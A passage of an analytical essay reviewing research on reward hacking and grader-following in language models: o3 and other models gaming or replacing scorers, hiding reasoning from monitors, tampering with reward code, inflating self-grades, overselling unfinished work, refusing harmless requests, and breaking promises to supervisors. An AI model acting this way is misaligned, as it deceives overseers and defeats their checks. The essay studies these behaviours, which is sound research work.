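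OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, which is unsurprising if users' approval was part of the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour like sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

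The optimisation-target frame explains well why a model rewarded more for approval does more of what people approve of. It is less clear about why this took the form of agreement and praise, because a model could also earn approval by being more accurate or by asking users to press the button. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to move. Agreement and praise are easy for a language model, which was trained on a great deal of both, and the reinforcement frame would lead to a similar prediction. OpenAI's account doesn't indicate whether the model had learned anything about the buttons. It also gives no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the thumbs signal contributed remains a judgement by people who saw the data.

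### Specific habits, far from the optimum

A released policy is seldom the best possible policy under its reward, with or without a penalty. Developers stop training when quality levels off, and Gao and colleagues' curves are a reason to do so.

Stopping early matters most for errors that are rare at the start. Suppose a third answer to the question in the earlier example has a probability of one in a billion but a score of 10. At β = 0.25, the formula multiplies its odds relative to the sound answer by e³⁶, so the best policy gives it almost every time. But a training run of a million samples would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Unless easier steps led up to it, the trained policy would keep giving either the sound answer or the flattering one, and a forecast based on the optimum would put nearly all the probability on an answer the policy almost never gives. The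 token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by search is a more extreme case, since the chat model would produce it about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts.

The behaviours that RLHF strengthens tend to be recognisable. *Over-Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's book, lists refusing harmless requests, sycophancy and repetitiveness. Gao and colleagues mention policies that gave very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. These behaviours exaggerate things that the starting model already did and that annotators often had reason to like. For example, it is right to refuse a dangerous request, and a longer answer often contains more information.

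A model that looked for whatever its reward model scored highest would have less reason to stay so close to its old habits. But a KL penalty or early stopping also keeps the policy near its starting point, which weakens this evidence. A model that perfectly understood its reward model, held to the same distance, might also choose length and flattery because they raise its score with the least change to the policy. Separating the two explanations would take a test like Højmark and colleagues', which changes the model's beliefs about its grader.

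### Fixed data and fresh samples

How much a policy exploits an error in its reward also depends on where its training examples come from. In online training, the policy keeps producing new responses and learns from their scores. In offline training, it learns from a fixed dataset. Some researchers argue that most famous cases of reward hacking, including the boat in CoastRunners, result from online training rather than from reinforcement learning as such. In experiments with simulated robots, offline methods often produced sensible behaviour even when the rewards were wrong. Many of these methods penalise actions missing from the data, which keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour.

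Critics reply that this safety comes from not trying anything new, and that developers use reinforcement learning to get abilities that nobody has demonstrated. A defender of the offline results answered that a simulated one-legged robot had learned to hop continuously from recordings in which many attempts ended in a fall. That behaviour is new, though only slightly beyond the data. Another reader suspected that one of the algorithms had ignored the wrong rewards because of poor design choices, and so would probably have ignored correct ones too.

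Language models provide a more direct test, because developers often train them on fixed preference data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the reward as r = β log(π*/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt, so any policy can be treated as containing its own reward model. As *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* explains, training then needs only one supervised objective, which raises this implicit reward for the response people chose relative to the one they rejected.

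DPO and similar methods also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences between answers in place of the gold score. It found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the objective changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

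Fixed data isn't enough to prevent over-optimisation. It limits which responses training can compare, but each update also changes the probability of responses that aren't in the data. The stronger claim, that offline methods are generally robust to a wrong reward, may still hold for the more pessimistic methods.

When developers periodically collect new human comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them, they correct its errors in the region the policy has just moved into. If the same total distance d is divided into k rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain in gold score of b × d × log k, where b is the constant from the curve for reinforcement learning. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × b × d. They derived this by assuming that the constants stay the same in every round, and expected it to fail for large k. Retraining would not correct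 the mistakes people make when they compare responses.

### Different scorers, different failures

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the essay that distinguished reflexes from the pursuit of reward, prompted a reply in August 2026. *Four LLM loss functions four flavors of LLM misalignment* matches each kind of training signal with a typical kind of bad behaviour:

| Training signal | Typical failure | Example |
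|---|---|---|
| Imitation of text | Any human vice, such as pride or jealousy | Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, which tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife |
| Human approval | Telling people what they want to hear | GPT-4o |
| An automatic check | Satisfying the check by any means | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents |
| Approval from another language model | Deceiving the judge on tasks it finds hard to assess | Models that oversell their work |

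As a rule of thumb, the more of one kind of training a model gets, the more of that failure it should show. This is a modest optimisation-target forecast. It predicts the behaviour that the scorer would approve of by mistake, without working out an optimum or assuming anything about motives, which the essay explicitly leaves aside. Its author also admits to relying on other people's reports rather than on heavy personal use of the models.

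One reader objected that imitation can't explain why the Bing chatbot was so much stranger than other models of its time, which had also learned from human text. Another thought that the last three rows all describe the same problem, a scorer that can be fooled or satisfied too literally, and that only the first row describes a different one.

A third reader suggested that GPT-4o's flattery also came from imitation, because it resembled infatuation, which is common in human writing. The evidence was that a model offered "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels" when asked for synonyms of an invented word for this sycophancy. This is fairly weak evidence, as someone else pointed out, but the idea fits the reinforcement account well. If it is right, the approval signal strengthened behaviour that the model had already learned in pretraining. A different model given the same thumbs-up data might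 have flattered people in a different style.

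## What reward hacking by language models shows

When an automatic check supplies the reward, language models often find ways to pass it without doing the task. This behaviour could come from a policy that pursues reward or from a habit that training reinforced, so it doesn't by itself prove, as many people think, that training produces policies that pursue reward. The usual name for the behaviour, "reward hacking", has also had two different meanings for at least a decade.

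### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used "reward hacking" for cases where a clever, easy solution formally satisfies an objective but goes against what the designer meant. They imagined an office-cleaning robot rewarded when there are no messes. It might cover a mess with something it can't see through, or disable its own vision so that it finds no messes.

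*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) later split reward hacking into two kinds. In reward gaming, now usually called specification gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function scores highly. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward function can in principle prevent gaming, but it doesn't help if the agent can bypass or change it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also defines tampering to exclude gaming. The robot that covers the mess is gaming its reward, while the one that disables its vision comes closer to tampering, since the reward depends on what it sees.

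When people asked Turner whether reward hacking had refuted his 2022 essay, he used a similar distinction in a later essay to argue that it hadn't. He had claimed that training won't produce systems that mainly value the reward signal itself. Nearly all the hacking people had observed, he said, was specification gaming, such as writing the expected test results into a program. He blames the word "reward" for the confusion and admits that he had drafted a partial concession before he noticed the problem himself.

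Turner is right that a model which hardcodes test results doesn't necessarily want reward. But we can't tell whether a model values reward from whether it games a test or tampers with it. It could game a test because it expects a reward, or tamper with one out of habit. Turner accepts that reward optimisation includes ordinary actions chosen because they maximise reward, and that nobody can yet test reliably why a model acted. Most hacking is specification gaming, which weakens one argument that models pursue reward but gives little reason to think they don't.

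### Cheating on METR's tasks

Some of the most detailed examples come from *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own. The paper concentrates on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. A scorer would time the program and compare its output with a known correct answer. The program that o3 wrote found and returned the answer the scorer had already computed, and disabled the step that allowed accurate timing. In another case, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. In a third, it replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success.

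The last two hacks changed the scoring mechanism, so Turner's account of the evidence is too broad. Replacing the evaluator is close to his own example of tampering, in which a model overwrites its reward function to return the largest possible number. However, METR points out that its evaluations give no reward, so the scores never changed o3's weights. METR treats the cheating as evidence of what o3 learned in training environments that presumably resembled the evaluations.

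METR found hacks in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, the rate was about 30 per cent, and on one task o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests the difference may be because models could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have given them the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

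Misunderstanding what people wanted does not fully explain o3's behaviour either. After o3 planned the graphics processor hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its hack did match. The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners, by contrast, had no representation of what its designers intended.

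METR also tested whether changing the prompt would stop o3 from hacking one task, using 20 runs for each prompt. According to the results that MIRI reproduces, o3 hacked in 16 runs with the original prompt and in 19 when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a third of the time, so the request may not have increased hacking, but it evidently didn't prevent it. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still hacked in 14 runs, although METR expected the model to notice that the story was contrived. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a separate check of five models in four scenarios, also found that o3 hacked the most, often against instructions.

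This persistence fits both accounts. A model would hack despite the request if it pursued its score and believed that only an automatic scorer would judge the result, or if its habit of hacking were strong enough.

A year later, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, about 71 hours when it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The last figure is well beyond what the tasks can measure reliably, and METR considers none of the three robust.

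In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what a hidden test suite contained. A fixed trick would hardly do this, because the model first had to obtain information about the tests. METR also observed a good deal of reasoning about the evaluation environment. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says that it didn't change its conclusions as a result.)

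METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible. It would worry more if a future model showed much less of it, because that model might have learned to evade detection. If METR is right, a fall in detected hacks would not by itself be evidence that models had stopped pursuing reward.

### What written reasoning can prove

Models often describe their hacks openly. METR built a classifier to look for hacking in a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR then read the 15 cases with the highest scores and 10 others picked at random. The flagged cases contained reasoning about hacking, much like what o3 wrote in its visible output.

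Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that another model could detect hacking by reading a reasoning model's thoughts. When training also heavily penalised thoughts that revealed hacking, the model learned to hide its intentions but still hacked. This is some experimental support for Cotra's worry that penalties for deception teach a model not to get caught.

Such reasoning is good evidence that a hack was deliberate. It is much weaker evidence of the motive. Turner lists four ways to read a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X":

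- The model is speaking loosely, and "reward" only means doing well.
- The model is repeating a pattern from its pretraining text, in which AIs reason about reward.
- The model wants reward as a means to something else.
- The model wants reward for its own sake.

Turner's 2022 essay argued only against the last reading. The third would still make the model a reward-seeker as Højmark and colleagues use the term. An experiment could change what the model believes its grader wants. A model that wanted reward should then change its behaviour, whereas one that was speaking loosely or repeating a pattern would probably behave much as before. Separating the last two readings would also require Turner's test, in which the model chooses between reward and the task.

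### A curriculum that ended in tampering

Turner's main experimental support comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic paper in which Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on increasingly serious ways to game its reward. The training began with agreeing with users' political views and went on to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward, which they had never trained it to edit.

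Anthropic reported that the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also hid the tampering. Turner says the model modified its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, which is close to the second count and leaves out most of the tampering. Still, 45 cases is only about one trial in 730. A model that mainly wanted reward should have tampered far more often when it was this easy, so the correction doesn't overturn Turner's conclusion.

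A model trained only to be helpful, without the curriculum, never tampered in 100,000 trials. The model trained on the curriculum tampered about once in 730 trials, which would be about 137 times in 100,000. Learning to game easier rewards therefore seems to have made tampering more likely, although training had never rewarded tampering. That rate is also high enough for further training to reinforce tampering if tampering raised the reward.

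### Models that grade themselves

Getting a model to corrupt its reward is much easier if the model supplies the reward itself. Africa and Ting (2026) tested this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. ("Wireheading", an older term for manipulating the measurement of reward, comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their own brains through electrodes.) The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence.

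In one condition, the model answered, graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and received that grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself in response to the same prompt, but its reward depended only on an external measure of accuracy. In a third, it didn't grade itself. The models in all three conditions trained with REINFORCE for 500 rounds.

Africa and Ting first prove that the best policy under self-grading always gives itself the maximum score of 1. If honest work earns at most r on average, and r is below 1, then claiming a 1 earns at least 1 − r more at that step. The model can still claim a 1 at every later step, so honest work can never make up the difference.

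The models inflated their grades. When Llama's grade on summaries was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, accuracy was about 0.20. Inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries, compared with 0.55 when the grade didn't affect the reward. On film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75 per cent of the answers right.

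Comparisons of inflation between tasks need care because inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that is right 75 per cent of the time can inflate its average grade by at most 0.25. The accuracy of a summary was its ROUGE score, which measures how many words or phrases it shares with a reference summary. A good summary can share few of them, so some of the 0.55 inflation may come from the strict measure and not from overconfidence. The difference between the two self-grading conditions is better evidence, because only the source of the reward changed.

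That difference can arise without a model pursuing reward. As with the two-action policy, training makes a grade above the baseline more likely and a grade below it less likely. The policy doesn't need to know that its grade is its reward, and these models couldn't tell from the shared prompt.

The same update may explain why accuracy was so poor. Africa and Ting reinforced the answer together with the grade, so a bad summary followed by a high grade also became more likely. Both frames predict the inflated grades. The optimisation-target frame does so in fewer steps, while the reinforcement frame also explains how a model could learn to inflate its grades without any concept of its reward. Africa and Ting warn that their results may not carry over to larger models, which could resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly.

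### What would prove Turner wrong

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, for three reasons. One, which he has already conceded, is that language models know about reward before reinforcement learning begins. *Demand characteristics* argues that this knowledge could lead to reward-seeking without any misaligned goal.

His second reason is that pretraining text is full of smart AIs that always try to get reward, and a model that sees itself as a smart AI may behave the same way. The third is that models have proved easier to steer than he expected, so someone who wanted a reward optimiser could probably make one. He suggests asking a model to complete tasks to get a high reward, then training it on the results with that request removed, much as Azarbal and her colleagues removed their instruction to pass the tests.

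Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser spontaneously. He would count this as wrong if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication described a trained system that met all of these conditions:

1. Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it takes the reward over 70 per cent of the time, in diverse contexts.
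2. The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward, and doesn't merely find unintended ways to complete tasks.

His second prediction, about the cause, fails only if the first one fails and evidence also rules out imitation of stories about AI. That evidence could be a replication with a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, a demonstration that the behaviour persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AIs have been reliably removed, or a credible analysis that traces the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

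None of the experiments above meets the first set of conditions, so together they rule out neither prediction. Anthropic's curriculum led to tampering in far fewer than 70 per cent of trials. Africa and Ting didn't give their models a choice between reward and the task, and METR didn't give o3 one. Højmark and colleagues ran a different test, in which they changed models' beliefs about what graders reward.

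In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about 52 supposed biases of reward models and trained it to exploit some of them. It then also exploited biases it hadn't been trained to exploit, although nothing connected them to the others except its belief that reward models favoured them all. This is strong evidence that a language model can learn to pursue what it thinks earns reward. The result doesn't count against Turner's prediction, because the researchers produced the behaviour on purpose.

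The third condition makes Turner's prediction harder to falsify than his 2022 claim. He defined a reward optimiser by its choices, whether or not it interferes with the reward signal. A model that always preferred a high score to finished work, but achieved high scores only by gaming tests, could fit his definition without falsifying the prediction.

### Reflexes and pursuit

Researchers can observe how a model's cheating changes when its circumstances change, even without knowing what the model wants. The essay that distinguished reflexes from the flexible pursuit of reward describes an imaginary case in which every sandbox (a sealed-off computer system) used in training has the same flaw, which one particular command exploits. A model with a reflex might later start every session with that command, even on machines where it does nothing. A model that was trying to get out of the sandbox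 would notice that the command had failed and look for a different flaw.

MIRI recounts a real case that looks like a reflex. One of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models trained against it learned to mention them, presumably without users asking. OpenAI then used those models' answers to train new models, several of which became fixated on the creatures. At the other extreme, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. They could not have done this with a memorised command, because by OpenAI's account they combined several methods of attack, including stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

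Other cases are harder to assign to either account. In a task about programming contests, METR often saw models assume that the answers were stored somewhere and write code to read them, when there were none. A habit left over from training would produce this behaviour, but so would a flexible search for answers based on a false belief. To distinguish the two, METR could convince the model that there are no stored answers and see whether it still looks for them.

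### Overselling in everyday work

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research, lists problems from his own work in 2026, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models oversell what they have done, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. When they work unsupervised for a long time on very hard tasks, they quite often cheat without making this clear. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and test some further ideas, it often left out substantial parts without saying so. An AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" commented on Greenblatt's piece but didn't dispute any of its particular claims.

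The essay on reflexes classes these problems as reflexes because they persist when users ask for something different. Greenblatt's details only partly support this. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its 200,000-token context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once), possibly to avoid running out of room. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens, yet it tends to start making excuses to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. That looks like a habit that no longer serves its purpose, although it isn't tied to a fixed number of tokens.

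Other details look more like pursuit of reward. The models mostly skipped difficult work whose absence was hard to notice. When an AI reviewer pointed out an omission, they often made an excuse, and the reviewer often accepted it. They responded much better when a human user hinted that something was missing. Their behaviour therefore depended on who was checking and what that checker would accept. But when Greenblatt asked a model directly whether it had completed the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't. A model trying to look successful would be more likely to lie, unless training had punished direct lies more reliably than omissions.

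Greenblatt's own explanation lies between the two. He calls the behaviour "apparent-success-seeking", meaning the models try in a fairly general way to look as if they have done well. He thinks a kludge of motives and habits drives much, perhaps most, of it, and that the main cause is bad grading of work that is hard to check. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45 per cent chance that it will be almost gone. He expects it to persist on work where even experts disagree about quality.

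People's experiences with reward hacking vary a lot. The writer who proposed the distinction uses GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day and has never seen it cheat, despite METR's results. He suspects that models pursue scores flexibly when a task looks like a graded exercise, and mostly behave as users want when it doesn't. He hasn't studied this systematically, but he found that models neglected everything else when he gave them a number to increase, and came much closer to what he wanted when he presented the same criteria as a guide.

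Several readers replied that hacking in ordinary coding is fairly common. One thought the important difference was between short exchanges with frequent human guidance and long runs without any. He had told models to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and later found that they had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and hardcoded the solutions to 10 others. This distinction could reconcile the two sets of experiences, because Greenblatt also works mostly with long, unsupervised runs. But such runs often have an explicit target, so it isn't clear whether the length of the run or the target matters more. Running the same long task with and without a visible score would help to separate the two effects.

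Another objection is that reflexes and pursuit may differ only in degree. By the generality argument, a model trained on a thousand kinds of sandbox may more easily learn to look for flaws than memorise a thousand commands. Reflexes could therefore turn into something like pursuit as developers diversify training. There is some evidence of a change in this direction. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as capabilities training went on.

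If models already pursued reward flexibly wherever they were graded, they should also attack the language models that judge the style and tone of their answers. One reader had seen no reports of such attacks. Models may be unable to carry them out, or may have no need to because a few stock phrases already satisfy the judges. Another possibility is that training for conversation has produced only habits, while training on hard technical tasks has produced something more flexible.

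In *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* (November 2026), Mallen, Deeb and Greenblatt of Redwood Research report that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to hack because it increases their score. If they are right, reflexes can't explain all of the cheating that METR found. But a model that hacks for a higher score might still choose a finished task over the reward if it could have only one.

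## Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Suppose a user wants working code and the grader rewards working code. A model that tries to help the user and a model that tries to please the grader will both write working code, so their answers won't distinguish them. More varied training may not separate them either. Moving the coin in CoinRun worked because an agent that ran to the end of the level then lost reward. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward loses no reward when the situation changes, so the update doesn't penalise it. To tell the two models apart, researchers have to find out what each would do if it believed that the grader rewarded something else.

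### Metagaming during o3's training

The simplest evidence is what models write about their graders. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 OpenAI post by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, tracks such writing during a part of o3's training that used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities, before any safety training.

They took the word "metagaming" from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. They say a model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. This counts even if the model is wrong about the oversight or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in an evaluation or in real use. In one test, a model was instructed not to use code for its calculations. In its private reasoning, it considered running code anyway, then decided against it because someone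 might see the tool calls.

In one kind of metagaming, the model remarks that a scenario looks like a test of alignment. The share of samples with such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on alignment evaluations, although the training included no alignment environments, and stayed at zero on capabilities evaluations. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both.

Longer reasoning, which would give a model more chances to mention its grader, doesn't explain the rise. In a scenario called Log Falsification, where the model can avoid a penalty by falsifying records, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. In another test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that a score above some threshold would block its deployment, and it talked about being evaluated much more often as training went on. They saw no such increase when they reversed the rule so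 that a low score blocked deployment. The model therefore hadn't simply picked up a habit of mentioning evaluations.

The model's actions changed less than its reasoning. In a scenario about hiding power-seeking answers from a safety board, its reasoning included more and more theories about what was being rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Successful reward hacking was very rare in the training environments throughout this period.

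Metagaming therefore grew without many hacks to reinforce it. This fits the reinforcement account, because rewarding an honest answer that passes also strengthens any reasoning about hidden tests that came before it. It also supports Turner's concession that training can strengthen a language model's thoughts about reward early on.

Safety training had mixed effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1 per cent of samples at the end of the capabilities run to 58.3 per cent in the released o3. On the test with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent and misaligned actions from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. In Log Falsification, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to be honest there for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about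 oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell which.

### Does metagaming have a boundary?

The writer who distinguished reflexes from the pursuit of reward objects that nobody can say where a scenario ends. Players of a tabletop game have read the rules, but a model has only the prompt. Suppose Alice and Bob give a model the same task. Bob wants it to think about how he will mark the work, since that is part of doing a good job, but Alice considers marking outside the task. Thinking about marking is then metagaming in Alice's case but not in Bob's. To work out whose prompt it has, the model must think about the person who wrote it, who is outside the scenario in both cases.

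The critic's favourite example is a transcript in which the prompt shows a benchmark question and asks whether it is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". The model tried to remember which dataset the question came from. The critic found the wording equally ambiguous and had to look up the dataset's paper to learn the official answer.

Schoen replied that the post has clearer examples, where the task doesn't mention monitoring or reward and the model brings them up itself. He said the post included the confusing transcript to show that a model's reasoning can be hard to classify as aligned or misaligned. Schoen agreed that the concept is loose and could be improved, and pointed out that the post doesn't treat metagaming as harmful in itself.

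The objection is a good argument against using metagaming as a standard for how models should think, because a model can't respect a boundary that only the author knows. It is a weaker argument against the measured rise, because a vague category can still reveal a change if the same judge applies it in the same way to early and late versions of a model. However, the critic couldn't find the instructions given to the judge, so it is hard to know exactly what changed.

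A bigger problem for the dispute over reward is that a model can write about its grader and then do what it would have done anyway. Counts of written reasoning can also miss differences between models. In evaluations designed to draw out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 from this run reasoned openly about graders at almost the same rate, in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. But early and late versions differed greatly when the researchers changed the models' beliefs about graders.

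### Teaching a model false beliefs

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly as a way to change a model's belief about its grader, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise a test. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, one model sided with users but explained that it did so because graders would reward that choice.

They therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the text of thousands of invented documents that treat some claim as true. One document is the script of a screencast about OpenAI's code graders, which supposedly favour list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) over for-loops. The documents describe only what somebody prefers, not AI models acting on the preference, because the fine-tuned model might imitate those models.

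The preferences concerned three matters of coding style with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether a program handles errors gracefully or stops at once. Each preference belonged to one of four "authorities": an OpenAI grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, or EU law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to follow it when writing code.

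The researchers first taught each model the preference of a single authority. When they tried this on models they had trained to please a known authority, behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents named, so the results were useless. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

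The researchers call this belief transfer. It may be partly a quirk of the technique, but it could also be sensible reasoning. A model that cares only about users might learn that graders reward comprehensions and infer that users probably like them too.

The solution was to teach two opposed preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the contrastive gap is:

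R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means it follows users. Belief transfer no longer explains a shift towards the grader, because the model has also learned that users want the opposite. The researchers used about 4,600 documents per authority for each copy and matched the amount of text.

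They usually report the gap in log-odds, replacing each share R with log(R / (1 − R)) before subtracting. A nine-point rise from 50 to 59 per cent is 0.36 in log-odds, but one from 90 to 99 per cent is 2.40. The scale helps when a model already does something almost always or almost never, which leaves little room for the percentage to move. They add one imaginary answer of each kind to the count to avoid infinite values.

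### Models with a known target

Højmark and colleagues tested the contrastive method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make each version, they gave the model tasks in which the three authorities conflicted and instructed it to serve one of them. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote the reasoning to present serving that authority as the model's own aim, and fine-tuned the model on the edited runs.

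On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each of the three models followed. In the test that set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two copies.

On three other coding evaluations, the method was right about the model trained to please the grader and the one trained to please the leadership, but it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this result to the model rather than the method. Gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before this training, and the user-pleasing version was the least consistent when asked whom it served. It named users 82 per cent of the time, while the other two named their own targets 99 and 94 per cent of the time.

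This explanation is plausible, but not all of the evidence supports it. In new tasks where the authorities disagreed, the user-pleasing model acted for its target 72 per cent of the time, compared with 67 and 70 per cent for the other two models. With 54 samples each, these rates are effectively equal. Training had still moved the user-pleasing model's gap towards users from where it was in the original gpt-oss-120b. A change between two versions of a model is therefore probably more reliable than the sign of a single gap.

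The fine-tuning also weakened the disposition that the procedure is meant to measure. After learning from the documents, the models acted for their targets in only 37 to 46 per cent of those tasks, though still about three times as often as for either of the other authorities.

### Four checkpoints of o3

The main measurement used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the o3 run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. Each checkpoint needed 36 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style features and two directions, for a total of 144.

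Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The grader's gap clearly grew on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on a set of programming exercises and on coding tasks combined with an ethical dilemma.

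Later checkpoints might just be better at absorbing or remembering the documents. The steady gaps between the other authorities are weaker evidence against this than they seem. Better memory would enlarge an existing preference for the grader, but it would not create a gap between users and leadership in a model that has no preference between them. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation, longer reasoning, and several others, and concluded that none adequately accounts for the rise.

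The result supports the optimisation-target frame only if the target is what the model believes is rewarded. The two copies in each comparison came from the same checkpoint, so reinforcement learning had rewarded them for the same things. They wrote different code because they had read different documents. A forecast based on the actual reward function would have missed this difference, whereas one based on each copy's beliefs about the reward would have been right more often as training went on.

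The reinforcement frame can explain the result if training strengthened the habit of working out what the grader will reward and doing it. The result is harder to explain with narrow habits alone, such as writing loops or mentioning hidden tests, because these would not lead a model to adopt a preference it has only just read about.

### A promise to a supervisor

A model gives up nothing by choosing one kind of quotation mark over another, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. In the scenario, the model can finish its coding task only with a restricted tool. To get access, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool.

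In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands finishing the task at all costs. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
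|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, or from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. The same documents also produced a gap in Log Falsification that was small early and large late.

The documents did not cause the dishonesty behind the 87 per cent figure, since the late checkpoint already broke its promise at about that rate before it learned from them. Believing that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, making it keep its promise despite what its developers supposedly wanted. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because honesty comes up so often in both.

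The researchers picked out one transcript in which the late checkpoint's reasoning is explicit. Its reasoning included the fact that the leadership would treat a broken commitment as a failure even if the task succeeded. It then considered reporting honestly that it couldn't finish, but predicted that the grader would run unit tests and fail it, so it made the promise and broke it.

The 9 per cent result is the closest any of these experiments comes to Turner's test, in which an agent chooses between the reward and the task. In about nine out of ten runs, the late checkpoint passed up a task it could have finished, apparently because it expected the grader to prefer that. But passing up the task also meant keeping a promise, which a language model may have other reasons to do. Even the early checkpoint kept its promise in 76 per cent of runs with the same documents. A result like this would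 also have to hold in diverse contexts before it counted against Turner's prediction.

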